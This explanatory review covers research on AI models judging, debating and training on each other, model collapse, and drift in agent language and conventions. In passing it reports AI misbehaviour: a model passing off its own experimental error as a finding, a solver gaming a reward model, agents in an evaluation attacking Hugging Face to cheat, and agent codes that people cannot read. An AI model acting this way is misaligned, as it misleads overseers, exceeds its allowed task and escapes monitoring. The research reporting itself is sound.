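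Models may also favour their own work. This is hard to measure, because a model that writes better answers should give itself higher marks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much.

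Hiding the author's name doesn't solve this. The judges in that experiment normally weren't told who had written what, and telling them reduced the bias by about 8%. Removing the marking criteria didn't reduce it. One plausible explanation is that favouritism and blind spots are partly the same thing. The beliefs that lead a model to write a wrong answer would also lead it to mark that answer as right, whether or not it recognises the answer as its own.

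*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks involving images and text, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the comparison found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

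The evidence on whether models favor their own work is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges gave significantly higher raw scores to their own work than to other models' work, two gave significantly lower scores, and five showed no clear difference. Kimi K2.6 gave its own work an average of 4.88 and others' work 3.79, while Grok 4.3 gave its own work 3.68 and others' work 4.35. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the apparent self-preference disappeared. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and on how researchers measure it, so a single figure for all models would be misleading.

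Models that review open-ended work have plenty of mistakes to find. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards in one round of these tests.

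*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer should have caught this mistake. Another copy of Astra might have done so, but if it had accepted the same explanation, its approval would only have made the false finding look better supported.

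### Possible remedies

One remedy is a judge from a different model family. This should remove the favouritism that models show towards others in their own family, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models with different strengths correct each other more. It can't remove mistakes that models from all the large companies share. After a commenter raised the issue, Elasky and colleagues planned to repeat their experiments with critics and judges from different families.

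Developers can also train models specifically to critique. Quanta Magazine reports that a group at New York University trained debaters to win, which further improved the accuracy of non-expert judges. Since a single critique provided most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, training models to write that one critique may be a more efficient way to get it. Earlier research found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Rewarding a critic for winning is risky because longer arguments can sway judges even when they are less persuasive, so the critic might learn to write at length instead of finding real mistakes.

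Tests outside the models are the strongest check on their judgments, because whether leukaemia cells respond to a drug doesn't depend on how Gemini rates the hypothesis. These tests are also slow and expensive, so Co-Scientist's tournament ranked many ideas and the laboratory tested only a few. Models can choose what to test, and the results can then be used to correct the models.

Somebody still has to check the tests. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several sets of problems because the answer keys were too often wrong. One was BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. In debates on it, critics' objections exposed cases in which the tests didn't match the written instructions, and the researchers used those objections to build a corrected version.

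## Do models keep what they learn from one another?

A model keeps what it gains from a critic or a debate only if developers save it as notes or train the model on something the exchange produced. Training also requires a way to choose which answers to reinforce, and the methods differ most in how they do this. Some use known answers or the rules of a game, while others use a vote or another model's evaluation.

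### Teaching a task in one sentence

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained small neural networks on 50 tasks like those psychologists use to study perception. In one task, the network receives two signals and must respond in the direction of the stronger one, while in another it must choose the weaker. For each task, the network also received a written instruction, which a language model helped convert into 64 numbers.

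The networks could follow instructions for tasks they had never practised. When the researchers left five tasks out of training, the best design averaged 83% on its first attempts at them, compared with 39% for a network that received an arbitrary code for each task instead of a sentence.

Riveland and Pouget then had one network write instructions for another. They gave the first network feedback on its responses instead of an instruction. Its weights stayed fixed, and the feedback changed only the 64 numbers that normally carried the instruction, until the network did the task well. A separate component, trained to put the network's internal activity into words, then wrote a description of the task for a partner network with the same design but different weights. About half of the descriptions did not appear in the training instructions.

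| What the partner received | Partner had practised the task | Partner had not |
|---|---|---|
| Description from a network that had practised the task | 93% | 78% |
| Description from a network that had not, with a writing component that had been trained on the task's instructions | 82% | 73% |
| Description when neither the network nor its writing component had trained on the task | 71% | 63% |
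| The 64 numbers, copied directly from a network that had practised the task | 31% | 28% |

A partner that has practised a task only needs to know which task to do, so the 93% partly reflects its earlier training. The 78% is better evidence of teaching, and it is close to the 83% that networks achieved with instructions written by people. Copying the 64 numbers worked badly because they had a different effect in a partner with different weights. Both networks had learned to interpret English sentences, which gave them a shared code.

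That code came from people, who wrote both the text used to train the language model and the instructions for the 50 tasks. The tasks also share many parts, so a network that has never practised "choose the weaker signal" in one setting may have done so in another. Reading a description did not change the partner's weights, so the partner could do the new task only while the description was in its input, although a saved copy could be used again later.

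### Learning to use a teacher's hints

Language models often fail to benefit from a better-informed partner. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to solve a differential equation. A teacher pointed out its mistake and later suggested a correction, but the model gave the same wrong answer three times. A copy given further training changed its answer after each hint and got it right on the third attempt.

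The teacher in these experiments could be the same model as the student, with the correct answer or the results of software tests added to its input. The researchers instructed it to give guidance without revealing the solution, and it revealed the solution in about 0.3% of the cases they checked.

During training, the student attempts a maths problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments and the student tries again. The reward is 1 if the student reaches the right answer before the turns run out, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to respond to hints in ways that lead to right answers.

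*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a closely related study by some of the same researchers, helps to explain why hints make hard problems useful for training. Its algorithm runs eight conversations about each problem, subtracts the average reward from each conversation's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (ignoring a discount for slower successes), so a success counts as +1.73 and a failure as −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the student learns nothing. A student that never solves a problem alone may solve it once or twice with hints, and it can learn from the difference in rewards.

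Klissarov and colleagues trained Flash only on maths, then tested it on abstract puzzles, programming and language puzzles, with a teacher still giving hints. Its average score rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a single answer to each problem, left the average at 31.9%. Two thirds of the gain came from the language puzzles, where the score rose from 42% to 56%. Without a teacher, the trained model also gained nearly five points on average across ten tasks, including mazes and Wordle, but it got worse at editing code.

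The researchers then trained the student to predict the teacher's comments as well, without seeing the correct answer. When tested on criticising and revising its own attempts, the student improved much more over several turns than it had before training. It even outperformed a model that received hints from a teacher that knew the answer. This suggests that a model can absorb some of the teacher's skill at finding mistakes. The training still depended on an outside verifier, since known answers determined both the rewards and the teacher's comments.

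Cook and colleagues call their method social meta-learning, after the way children learn to learn from other people. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, on conversations of up to four turns, and it still benefited from feedback in conversations of ten turns. Training on maths helped it use feedback on programming, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more useful hints during the test, but using one for training made little difference.

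The training also helped when a maths problem was split across several messages. Gemma's score on such problems rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With an extra stage of training on examples of useful questions, the model became over five times more likely to ask for clarification.

In both studies, the lasting gain is a better ability to use feedback. What a student learns about a particular problem is still lost when the conversation ends, and Klissarov and colleagues leave open how to make it permanent.

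### One round of training without an answer key

Several of the researchers who introduced multi-agent debate later used it to produce training data. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Subramaniam, Du and colleagues start with six copies of one model. Three "generators" write first answers and three "critics" revise them. Nobody tells the copies which answers are right.

Consider the sum 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which equals 246. A training round might go like this:

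1. Generators A and C answer 246. Generator B miscalculates 15 × 21 as 305 and answers 236.
2. Each critic takes over one generator's answer, reads a summary of the other two and writes a revised solution. All three now answer 246.
3. The final vote is 246, and the software treats this as the correct answer.
4. Generators A and C each train on their own first solution. Generator B gets no example from this question.
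5. Critic B trains on a record that goes from a wrong answer to the accepted one. Critics A and C train on records in which the accepted answer stayed the same. The researchers set the proportion of each kind.
6. The six updated copies debate the questions again.

Each copy trains on a different set of solutions, which is meant to keep their methods varied. If every copy trained on the same set, they would become more alike and have less to learn from each other.

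The round can also go wrong. If A and C both made B's mistake while B answered correctly, critic B might switch to their answer and the vote would be 236. Generators A and C would then train on faulty arithmetic, and critic B would train on a change from a right answer to a wrong one, labelled as a successful correction. The method therefore needs the final vote to be right much more often than wrong.

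Subramaniam and colleagues trained four models on 500 competition maths problems from the easier levels and tested them on another 500. The table shows percentage scores after one round.

| | Phi-3 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained copy | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Untrained copies, debating | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| One copy trained on the debates, working alone | 50.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
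| Identical trained copies, debating | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| Specialised trained copies, debating | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 |

Specialised copies did best, but they still had to debate every question. The third row shows how well one model did working alone after training. Its gain over an untrained copy ranges from 0.6 points for Mistral to 4.6 for Phi-3. Most of the scores have a standard error of about two points, so these gains could be largely chance. Results varied more on grade-school maths, where Mistral working alone rose from 35.6% to 51.2% and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.6% to 75.0%.

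### Training one model to replace the debate

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a single model to perform as well as a debating team with a fraction of the computation. Three agents debate each question and are told to look for errors in their own work, criticise their peers and add a new reasoning step before changing an answer. One model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to match the answer they settle on. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the debate for the next round of training.

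The reward has three parts: 2 points for matching the debate's answer, 0.5 for the right format, and 0.5 × e^(−length/120) for brevity, where length is the number of tokens. If the debate settles on 246 for the sum above, a well-formatted solution of 120 tokens that gives 246 earns 2 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.68 points. One that gives 236 earns 0.68. If the debate settles on 236, these rewards swap, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

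The table shows the results for GSM-Plus, a harder version of a grade-school maths test, after one round.

| Model | Alone, before training | Three agents debating | Alone, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 45.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
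| Llama 3.1-8B | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

Here a single model clearly keeps the gain, and even does slightly better than the debate that trained it. Some of the gain carries over to other tests. After training on the original grade-school problems, all six models improved on GSM-Plus, by 1.0 to 9.2 points, and five improved on commonsense questions. But some scores fell after training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, dropped from 90.7% to 88.3% on the original problems.

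It is less clear that the models learned from the arguments. The reward depends only on the debate's final answer, so a majority vote could provide the same kind of target. Questions the agents agreed on immediately were also useful. The smallest model reached 51.6% when trained only on questions that had led to a debate and 55.9% when trained on all the questions, although it also had more examples in the second case.

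Subramaniam and colleagues come closest to the comparison that would settle this. In one of their baselines, a model trained on answers chosen by vote, and its copies then voted on the test questions. In another setup, identical copies trained on debates and then debated the test questions. Voting and debate produced almost the same scores for Mistral (18.9% and 19.2%) and Llama 3 (52.2% and 52.4%). Debate scored 3.4 points higher for GPT-3.5 and 8.2 points higher for Phi-3. However, debate was used in both training and testing, and it needed twice as many answers per test question as voting.

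### Learning from different models

If the models differ, each can also gain knowledge that only its partners had. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), three models produce joint answers, each model trains on those answers, and the improved models work together again. In the basic version, each model learns to imitate the team's output without any reward. A second version also trains each model on its own answers and the strongest model's, so that the three don't become too similar.

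Feng and colleagues report that, across 15 tests and several ways of combining the models, single models improved by an average of 8.0% and teams by 14.9%. They ran three rounds and kept whichever version scored best on a separate set of questions. Scoring those questions required known answers, so the process relied partly on information from outside the models.

Some other ways of combining the models scored higher than conversation. With three specialised versions of one Qwen model, the average score was 53.4 when a program sent each question to the most suitable model, 52.7 when the researchers merged the models' weights, and 50.3 when the models debated. Averaging the models' probabilities for each next token came last, with 42.9.

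A weak model could improve just by copying a stronger one, but the strongest models improved too. When three general-purpose models from different developers debated and trained on the results, the best single score rose from 81.7% to 84.3% on competition maths and from 32.8% to 35.0% on TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and maths.

### Games and invented tasks

All of these methods start with a supply of questions. Self-play can do without one, because each game creates new positions to think about. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both sides of three text-based games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and reinforcement learning updates the weights that both players share.

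Some roles are easier than others, so the software subtracts the average result for each role in each game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4, a win for that player counts as +0.6 and a win for the second player counts as +1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

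With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests, mostly of maths and science, although it had trained only on games. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model reached 39.7%. Playing against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the model had found ways to exploit it. In self-play, the model won 50% to 52% of games against a recent version of itself, so it always had an opponent of similar strength.

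Liu and colleagues think habits learned in the games carried over to maths. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games they analysed and in 71% of its maths solutions. The cases might be folding and calling in poker, or the possible values of n in an equation.

Another kind of self-play has no fixed game. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a pattern common to several methods, in which a "Challenger" invents tasks and a "Solver" attempts them. The reward for both comes from a verifier or from how well the Solver's answers agree with one another. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies this pattern to ordinary requests, such as explaining how two kinds of school differ. One copy of Llama 3.2-3B plays both roles.

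The Solver writes several answers to each request, and a separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scores them. Training then makes the Solver more likely to give the answers that scored above average. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score. If three requests lead to averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, training favours the kind of request that got 0.2, because the Solver did worst on it.

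In some runs, the Solver began to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this was helpful, because one reward model gave high scores to answers written as Python code. Kuba and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 and added this rating to both players' rewards, so the Challenger gained nothing from requests that were hard only because they made no sense. A separate penalty kept the trained model from moving too far from the original.

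With this safeguard, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by GPT-4o. A copy of the original would win a third, since ties count separately. Conventional training on human-provided requests achieved almost the same result, 40.9%. Adding self-play after conventional training raised the win rate to 43.1% with the safeguard but lowered it to 40.0% without it.

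None of the seven points in the safeguard's rating specifically covers whether the answer is true. After 1,000 training steps, the Challenger asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres, and the Solver stated that the pressure there is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times. Kuba and colleagues accept that, without a verifier, the reward model's judgement limits how good the Solver can become.

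### New ability or better use of old ability?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its single-attempt score improves greatly, but the model could already solve the problem before training.

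Better evidence of new ability would be a problem that the model failed 64 times before training and regularly solved afterwards. This would not be conclusive, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 94% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Making such a rare success reliable would still be as useful in practice as a new ability. Most of the scores in these studies come from one answer per question, or from one team answer, so they don't show whether training created a new ability or made a rare success reliable.

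The results from *SPIRAL* mostly suggest that the models got better at using abilities they already had. Two Qwen base models, which had been through pre-training but not the usual later stages, gained more than ten points each. Models with more training gained much less. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%. Kuhn poker is a three-card game that doesn't teach algebra, so it probably led the model to apply its existing knowledge more carefully.

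The same explanation fits training on votes and debates, which reinforces answers that at least one copy has already given. This training can make a model give its most common answer more consistently, but it rarely rewards a correct solution that only one copy in 20 finds, because the others usually outvote it.

However, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs still improved, even though it had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Feng and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They found that the number of problems that neither the team nor any of its members could solve fell during training. But their models pick tokens at random, so a model may have failed some of those problems the first time by chance. A model may also have learned a method from a teammate, which would be a new ability for that model but not for the group.

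Even when a model correctly answers a previously unsolved problem, its explanation may be wrong. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a message passes through a long chain of channels, each of which may flip a bit. After training, a model correctly answered that no information gets through in the limit. Its explanation was that at least one error becomes certain. But two flips cancel out, and if a channel flipped every bit, the receiver could recover the message by flipping them all back. The information is lost because each bit eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right. Training based only on final answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

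Most of the gains therefore come from better use of abilities the models already had, at least in these experiments, which used mostly small models. New abilities seem more likely when the models know different things, or when a verifier can identify a rare success. A model that learns to repeat that success can attempt problems that build on it. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search.

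### How many rounds do the gains last?

In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, the first round produced nearly all the improvement. In the second round, models with at least seven billion weights gained at most 0.8 points and more often lost between 0.4 and 1.4. The smallest Qwen model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus but stayed well above its starting score. Making the small models' answers less random in later rounds reduced these losses.

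Subramaniam and colleagues got further by keeping the copies different. Over five rounds, their specialised Phi-3 team improved from 58.8% to 66.0% on competition maths, and their Mistral team improved from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the copies shared one set of weights, performance peaked after the first round and then declined, while their answers became more alike. These are team scores, so they don't show whether any specialised copy would have kept improving when answering alone.

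Training a model on agreement among its copies tends to stop helping once the copies agree. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, but it averages only 50% because its answers vary. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its score to 60%. All the copies would then agree, so every answer would earn the same reward and the model would have nothing left to learn from those questions. It would also be certain of its wrong answers to the other 40. Real training can do somewhat better, because practice on one question can help with another. That may be how the models trained by Srivastava and colleagues outperformed the debates they had learned from.

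A Challenger can keep supplying new tasks, and Kuba and colleagues found that their safeguard let training continue more or less indefinitely. But stable training does not necessarily keep improving the model. Theirs got worse at some kinds of request, including those people typically send to chatbots, probably because the Challenger wrote in a more orderly style than real users do. They hope to make the tasks more varied in future work. Without variety from the Challenger or an outside source, repeatedly training models on their own output can end in model collapse.

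## What goes wrong when machines learn mainly from each other?

In a closed loop, machines learn only from material that machines made, and no verifier checks it. The best-studied result is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy over generations of training. Even without training, agents that talk mostly to each other may drift away from ordinary language or settle on an unsupported opinion. A model can also pick up another model's habits from data that never mentions them.

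### Losing the rare cases

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of model collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the finding this way: the rare cases in the original data, called its "tails", disappear.

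The simplest version needs only a bell curve. It starts with 100 random values from a curve with a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out the values are). The mean and variance of those values define a new curve, 100 values from that curve define the next one, and so on.

The curve tends to get narrower. The variance of a sample is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, and that mean always lies closer to the sampled values than the true centre does. With 100 values, this makes the variance 1% too small on average. After t generations the expected variance is

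(1 − 1/100)ᵗ

which is about 37% after 100 generations. A few runs that happen to grow wider pull up this average, and in half of all runs the variance ends below about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual correction, keeps the expected variance at 1, but half the runs still end below about 36%. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that the variance eventually reaches zero, leaving a single point.

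Text loses variety in a similar way. Suppose one text in 100 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 300 texts from the one before. Even if every model reproduces topics in the proportions it was given, there is a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that the first sample leaves out the disease, and then no later model can bring it back. Otherwise, the share of texts mentioning it moves up or down at random, much as the number of right answers did when debating agents copied each other. Overall, there is a 99% chance that mentions of the disease eventually disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

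Larger samples slow the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) allows the sample size to change with each generation. If the sample grew from 100 to 200, then 300 and so on, the bell curve would keep about 95% of its variance after 100 generations, though the variance would still shrink very slowly towards zero.

### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained language models and other generative models, and found that the models collapsed when new data replaced the old each time, but not when it was added to the old data.

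The bell curve shows why. If every batch of 100 values stays in the pile, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of it. Its random error then moves the pile's mean only 1/k as far, and the expected loss of variance in that generation falls from 1% to 1%/k². These losses shrink so fast that their total stays small:

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

The product is about 98.4% after 100 generations and never falls below 98%. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proves a comparable result for a sequence of linear models, whose error stays under a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

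The disagreement has narrowed since then. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable, but only for models that train exclusively on synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that, because they kept the human data in the training set. The review also reports that larger models are more prone to collapse and that recovery from it is nearly impossible, so it matters that developers keep the original data from the start.

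Researchers still disagree about which arrangement resembles real training. Developers normally keep their old text, and human writing stays on the web alongside machine-made text, which supports the optimistic reply. But if every generation adds as much machine-made text as there was human text at the start, only 1% of the total is human after 100 generations, and a developer who can train on only part of the total may use little of that human text. The self-training methods in the previous section are closer to the pessimistic case, since each new round often trains the model on newly generated answers.

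Keeping the data prevents a loss of information but doesn't add any. In the example, the pile keeps what the first 100 values revealed about the original curve, and the other 9,900 add nothing. Different models can do better, because one may have been trained on data that another lacked. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) finds that models can learn unfamiliar concepts from one another this way, but that their performance on shared tasks can also become more alike.

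### Facebook's negotiating bots

Machines can also lose the language they started with. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of programs that bargain over books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private point values for the objects, and the two had to agree on who got what. The programs first learned to imitate human negotiations, then practised against each other and were rewarded for the points they won.

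When the researchers updated both programs during this practice, the messages stopped resembling English. One program repeated phrases such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward depended only on the deal, so bad English carried no penalty as long as the other program responded usefully. Dhruv Batra, a researcher at the laboratory, compared it to repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The researchers solved this by updating only one of the two programs. The other remained a fixed imitation of human negotiators, so the learner had to keep using language that its partner could interpret.

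SmarterArticles' commentary *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) says Facebook made an ordinary change to a training run and did not panic. Newspapers had reported that the company shut down its robots after they invented a secret language. Nobody had rewarded the programs for being understood, and they were not trying to hide anything from people.

### Jargon in simulated towns

The Facebook programs drifted because training changed their weights. Recent agents can develop jargon without any change to their weights, because earlier messages stay in their input or stored notes. Emergence, an AI company in New York, put agents in simulated towns. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) compares these towns to the game SimCity. In the second of two runs, 80 agents lived in eight towns for 16 days. They held jobs, spent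 a currency and voted on rules. Every agent in a town ran the same model, except in one town that mixed several.

SmarterArticles reports that in the first days, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of the messages from agents running Google's Gemini, 50% from OpenAI's models, over 40% from Claude and 20% from DeepSeek. Messages from agents running Qwen and Mistral remained mostly readable, although the Mistral agents repeated "the ledger remembers" thousands of times as a warning that past actions would count against someone.

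Much of the jargon makes sense once explained. A "cold read" was a check by someone with no stake in the result, and "cold hands" were the people who did it. A Claude agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time" describes a document that improved after three independent reviews. The shorthand saves the agents from explaining the idea every time. But Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that some messages used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. Baronchelli, who has studied shared conventions for two decades, adds that nobody has shown that the agents are inventing a whole language or hiding their conversations on purpose.

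Mixing models may reduce the jargon. In *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, a short commentary on the Northeastern article, Downes (2026) reports that agents adopted less slang when different models took part. This could be because the same odd phrases come naturally to agents running the same model, while a different model needs a clearer explanation. The evidence is thin, though, because Emergence ran each town only once and agents in the mixed town still used "cold read" 1,472 times.

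### When shorthand helps

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested the causes of drift in a controlled experiment. One agent could see an alien's symptoms and treat it, but only a second agent had the list of treatments. Each character they sent used one second of the available time. The researchers varied the time limit and whether the agents could talk freely between rounds about how to improve their messages. They ran each of three models ten times in every condition, for a total of 120 runs of 15 rounds each.

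The agents went on using English when they had 2,000 seconds. When they had 150 seconds and could confer between rounds, they developed terse codes that people couldn't read. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model of English to predict, averaged 320 with plenty of time and no chance to confer, and 1,700 under time pressure with a chance to confer. The codes had rules that let agents build and understand combinations they had never seen.

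Here the drift helped the agents, since under time pressure they needed the shorter messages to succeed often. A newcomer could learn a code by watching earlier rounds, without seeing the discussions that had defined it. Weaker models such as Llama 3.3 70B never developed a code of their own but could learn one that stronger models had made. But a person checking the messages can no longer tell whether they are sensible.

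Long interaction doesn't always have this effect. In *SCARCE* (2026), agents negotiated over several rounds, and the wording of their private reasoning barely changed. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to 12%. This result is compatible with Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' explanation, because private reasoning doesn't have to fit into a short message or suit a partner.

A group can also develop a distinct vocabulary without its members changing how they write. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) studied communities on a social network for AI agents. One community that discussed infrastructure moved from general technical terms to the language of regulation. The study attributes such shifts mainly to communities attracting and keeping agents that already wrote that way. This explanation is less likely for Emergence's towns, which each began with ten agents.

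### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents can also settle on a shared opinion without evidence for it. *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) measured this tendency. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and picked again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for agreeing.

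According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, all ten models tended to follow the majority, and all obeyed the same law that physicists use to describe magnets. If m is the lead of one option over the other, the probability that an agent picks the leading option is

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as βm grows. β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the lead attracts an agent. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold A and 40 hold B, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent picks A with 77% probability. That is more than A's current 60% share, so the lead tends to grow until nearly everyone has chosen A. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the lead tends to shrink. At the boundary, β = 1, a small lead neither grows nor shrinks on average.

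The majority force weakens as a group gets larger, so each model has a size beyond which its groups usually stay split. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, gives these limits:

| Model | Approximate largest group that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000, possibly more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000, the largest group tested |

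More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so greater capability doesn't seem to remove the tendency. The experiment did not test whether these agents would follow a wrong majority, since neither option was right. In the small discussions described earlier, agents that started in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Agreement among a thousand agents may therefore be no stronger evidence than the few first choices that happened to decide the outcome.

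### Biases that no single agent has

Groups can also reach a consensus that their members would reject if asked alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents had to settle on one word from a pair. Larger groups became more predictable until one word was practically certain to win, according to a summary by City St George's, a university in London. This took as few as two agents for some combinations of model and words, and around ten thousand for others. When the words were "straight" and "gay", Llama agents individually preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved to "gay". A developer who tested only single agents or groups of five would have missed the reversal.

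An established convention can still change. City St George's reports that in a related 2025 experiment, a small group of agents committed to a different name could switch everyone else to it. Such a minority could correct a bad convention or overturn a good one.

Baronchelli describes agents that developed their own conventions after finding a shared message board while OpenAI was evaluating them. They used signals such as HOLD and VETO, and some began to sign messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. One of their projects was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which they hoped would help them cheat on the evaluation. The conventions didn't cause the attack, but they helped the agents coordinate it. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined because it seemed useful to the group.

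### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic found another kind of convergence when it let copies of Claude talk without a task. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on pre-release tests, describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

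Anthropic hadn't intentionally trained Claude to do this. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the models had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful.

A small preference could be enough to produce this pattern. Each reply becomes the other copy's input, so if every reply makes a theme 10% more prominent than in the previous message, the theme is 17 times as prominent after 30 replies. A human partner would usually change the subject or ask for something, but an identical copy has the same preference and adds to the same theme. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for why the theme is spiritual. The conversations are not evidence that Claude has spiritual experiences, and they did not improve anything that Anthropic measured.

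Free conversation doesn't always make copies of a model more alike. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) put ten copies of Claude 2.1 in a simulated cocktail party and let them choose their own partners over 30 rounds. Pairs that often met developed their own topics and moved further from the group's average, while occasional partners moved closer to it.

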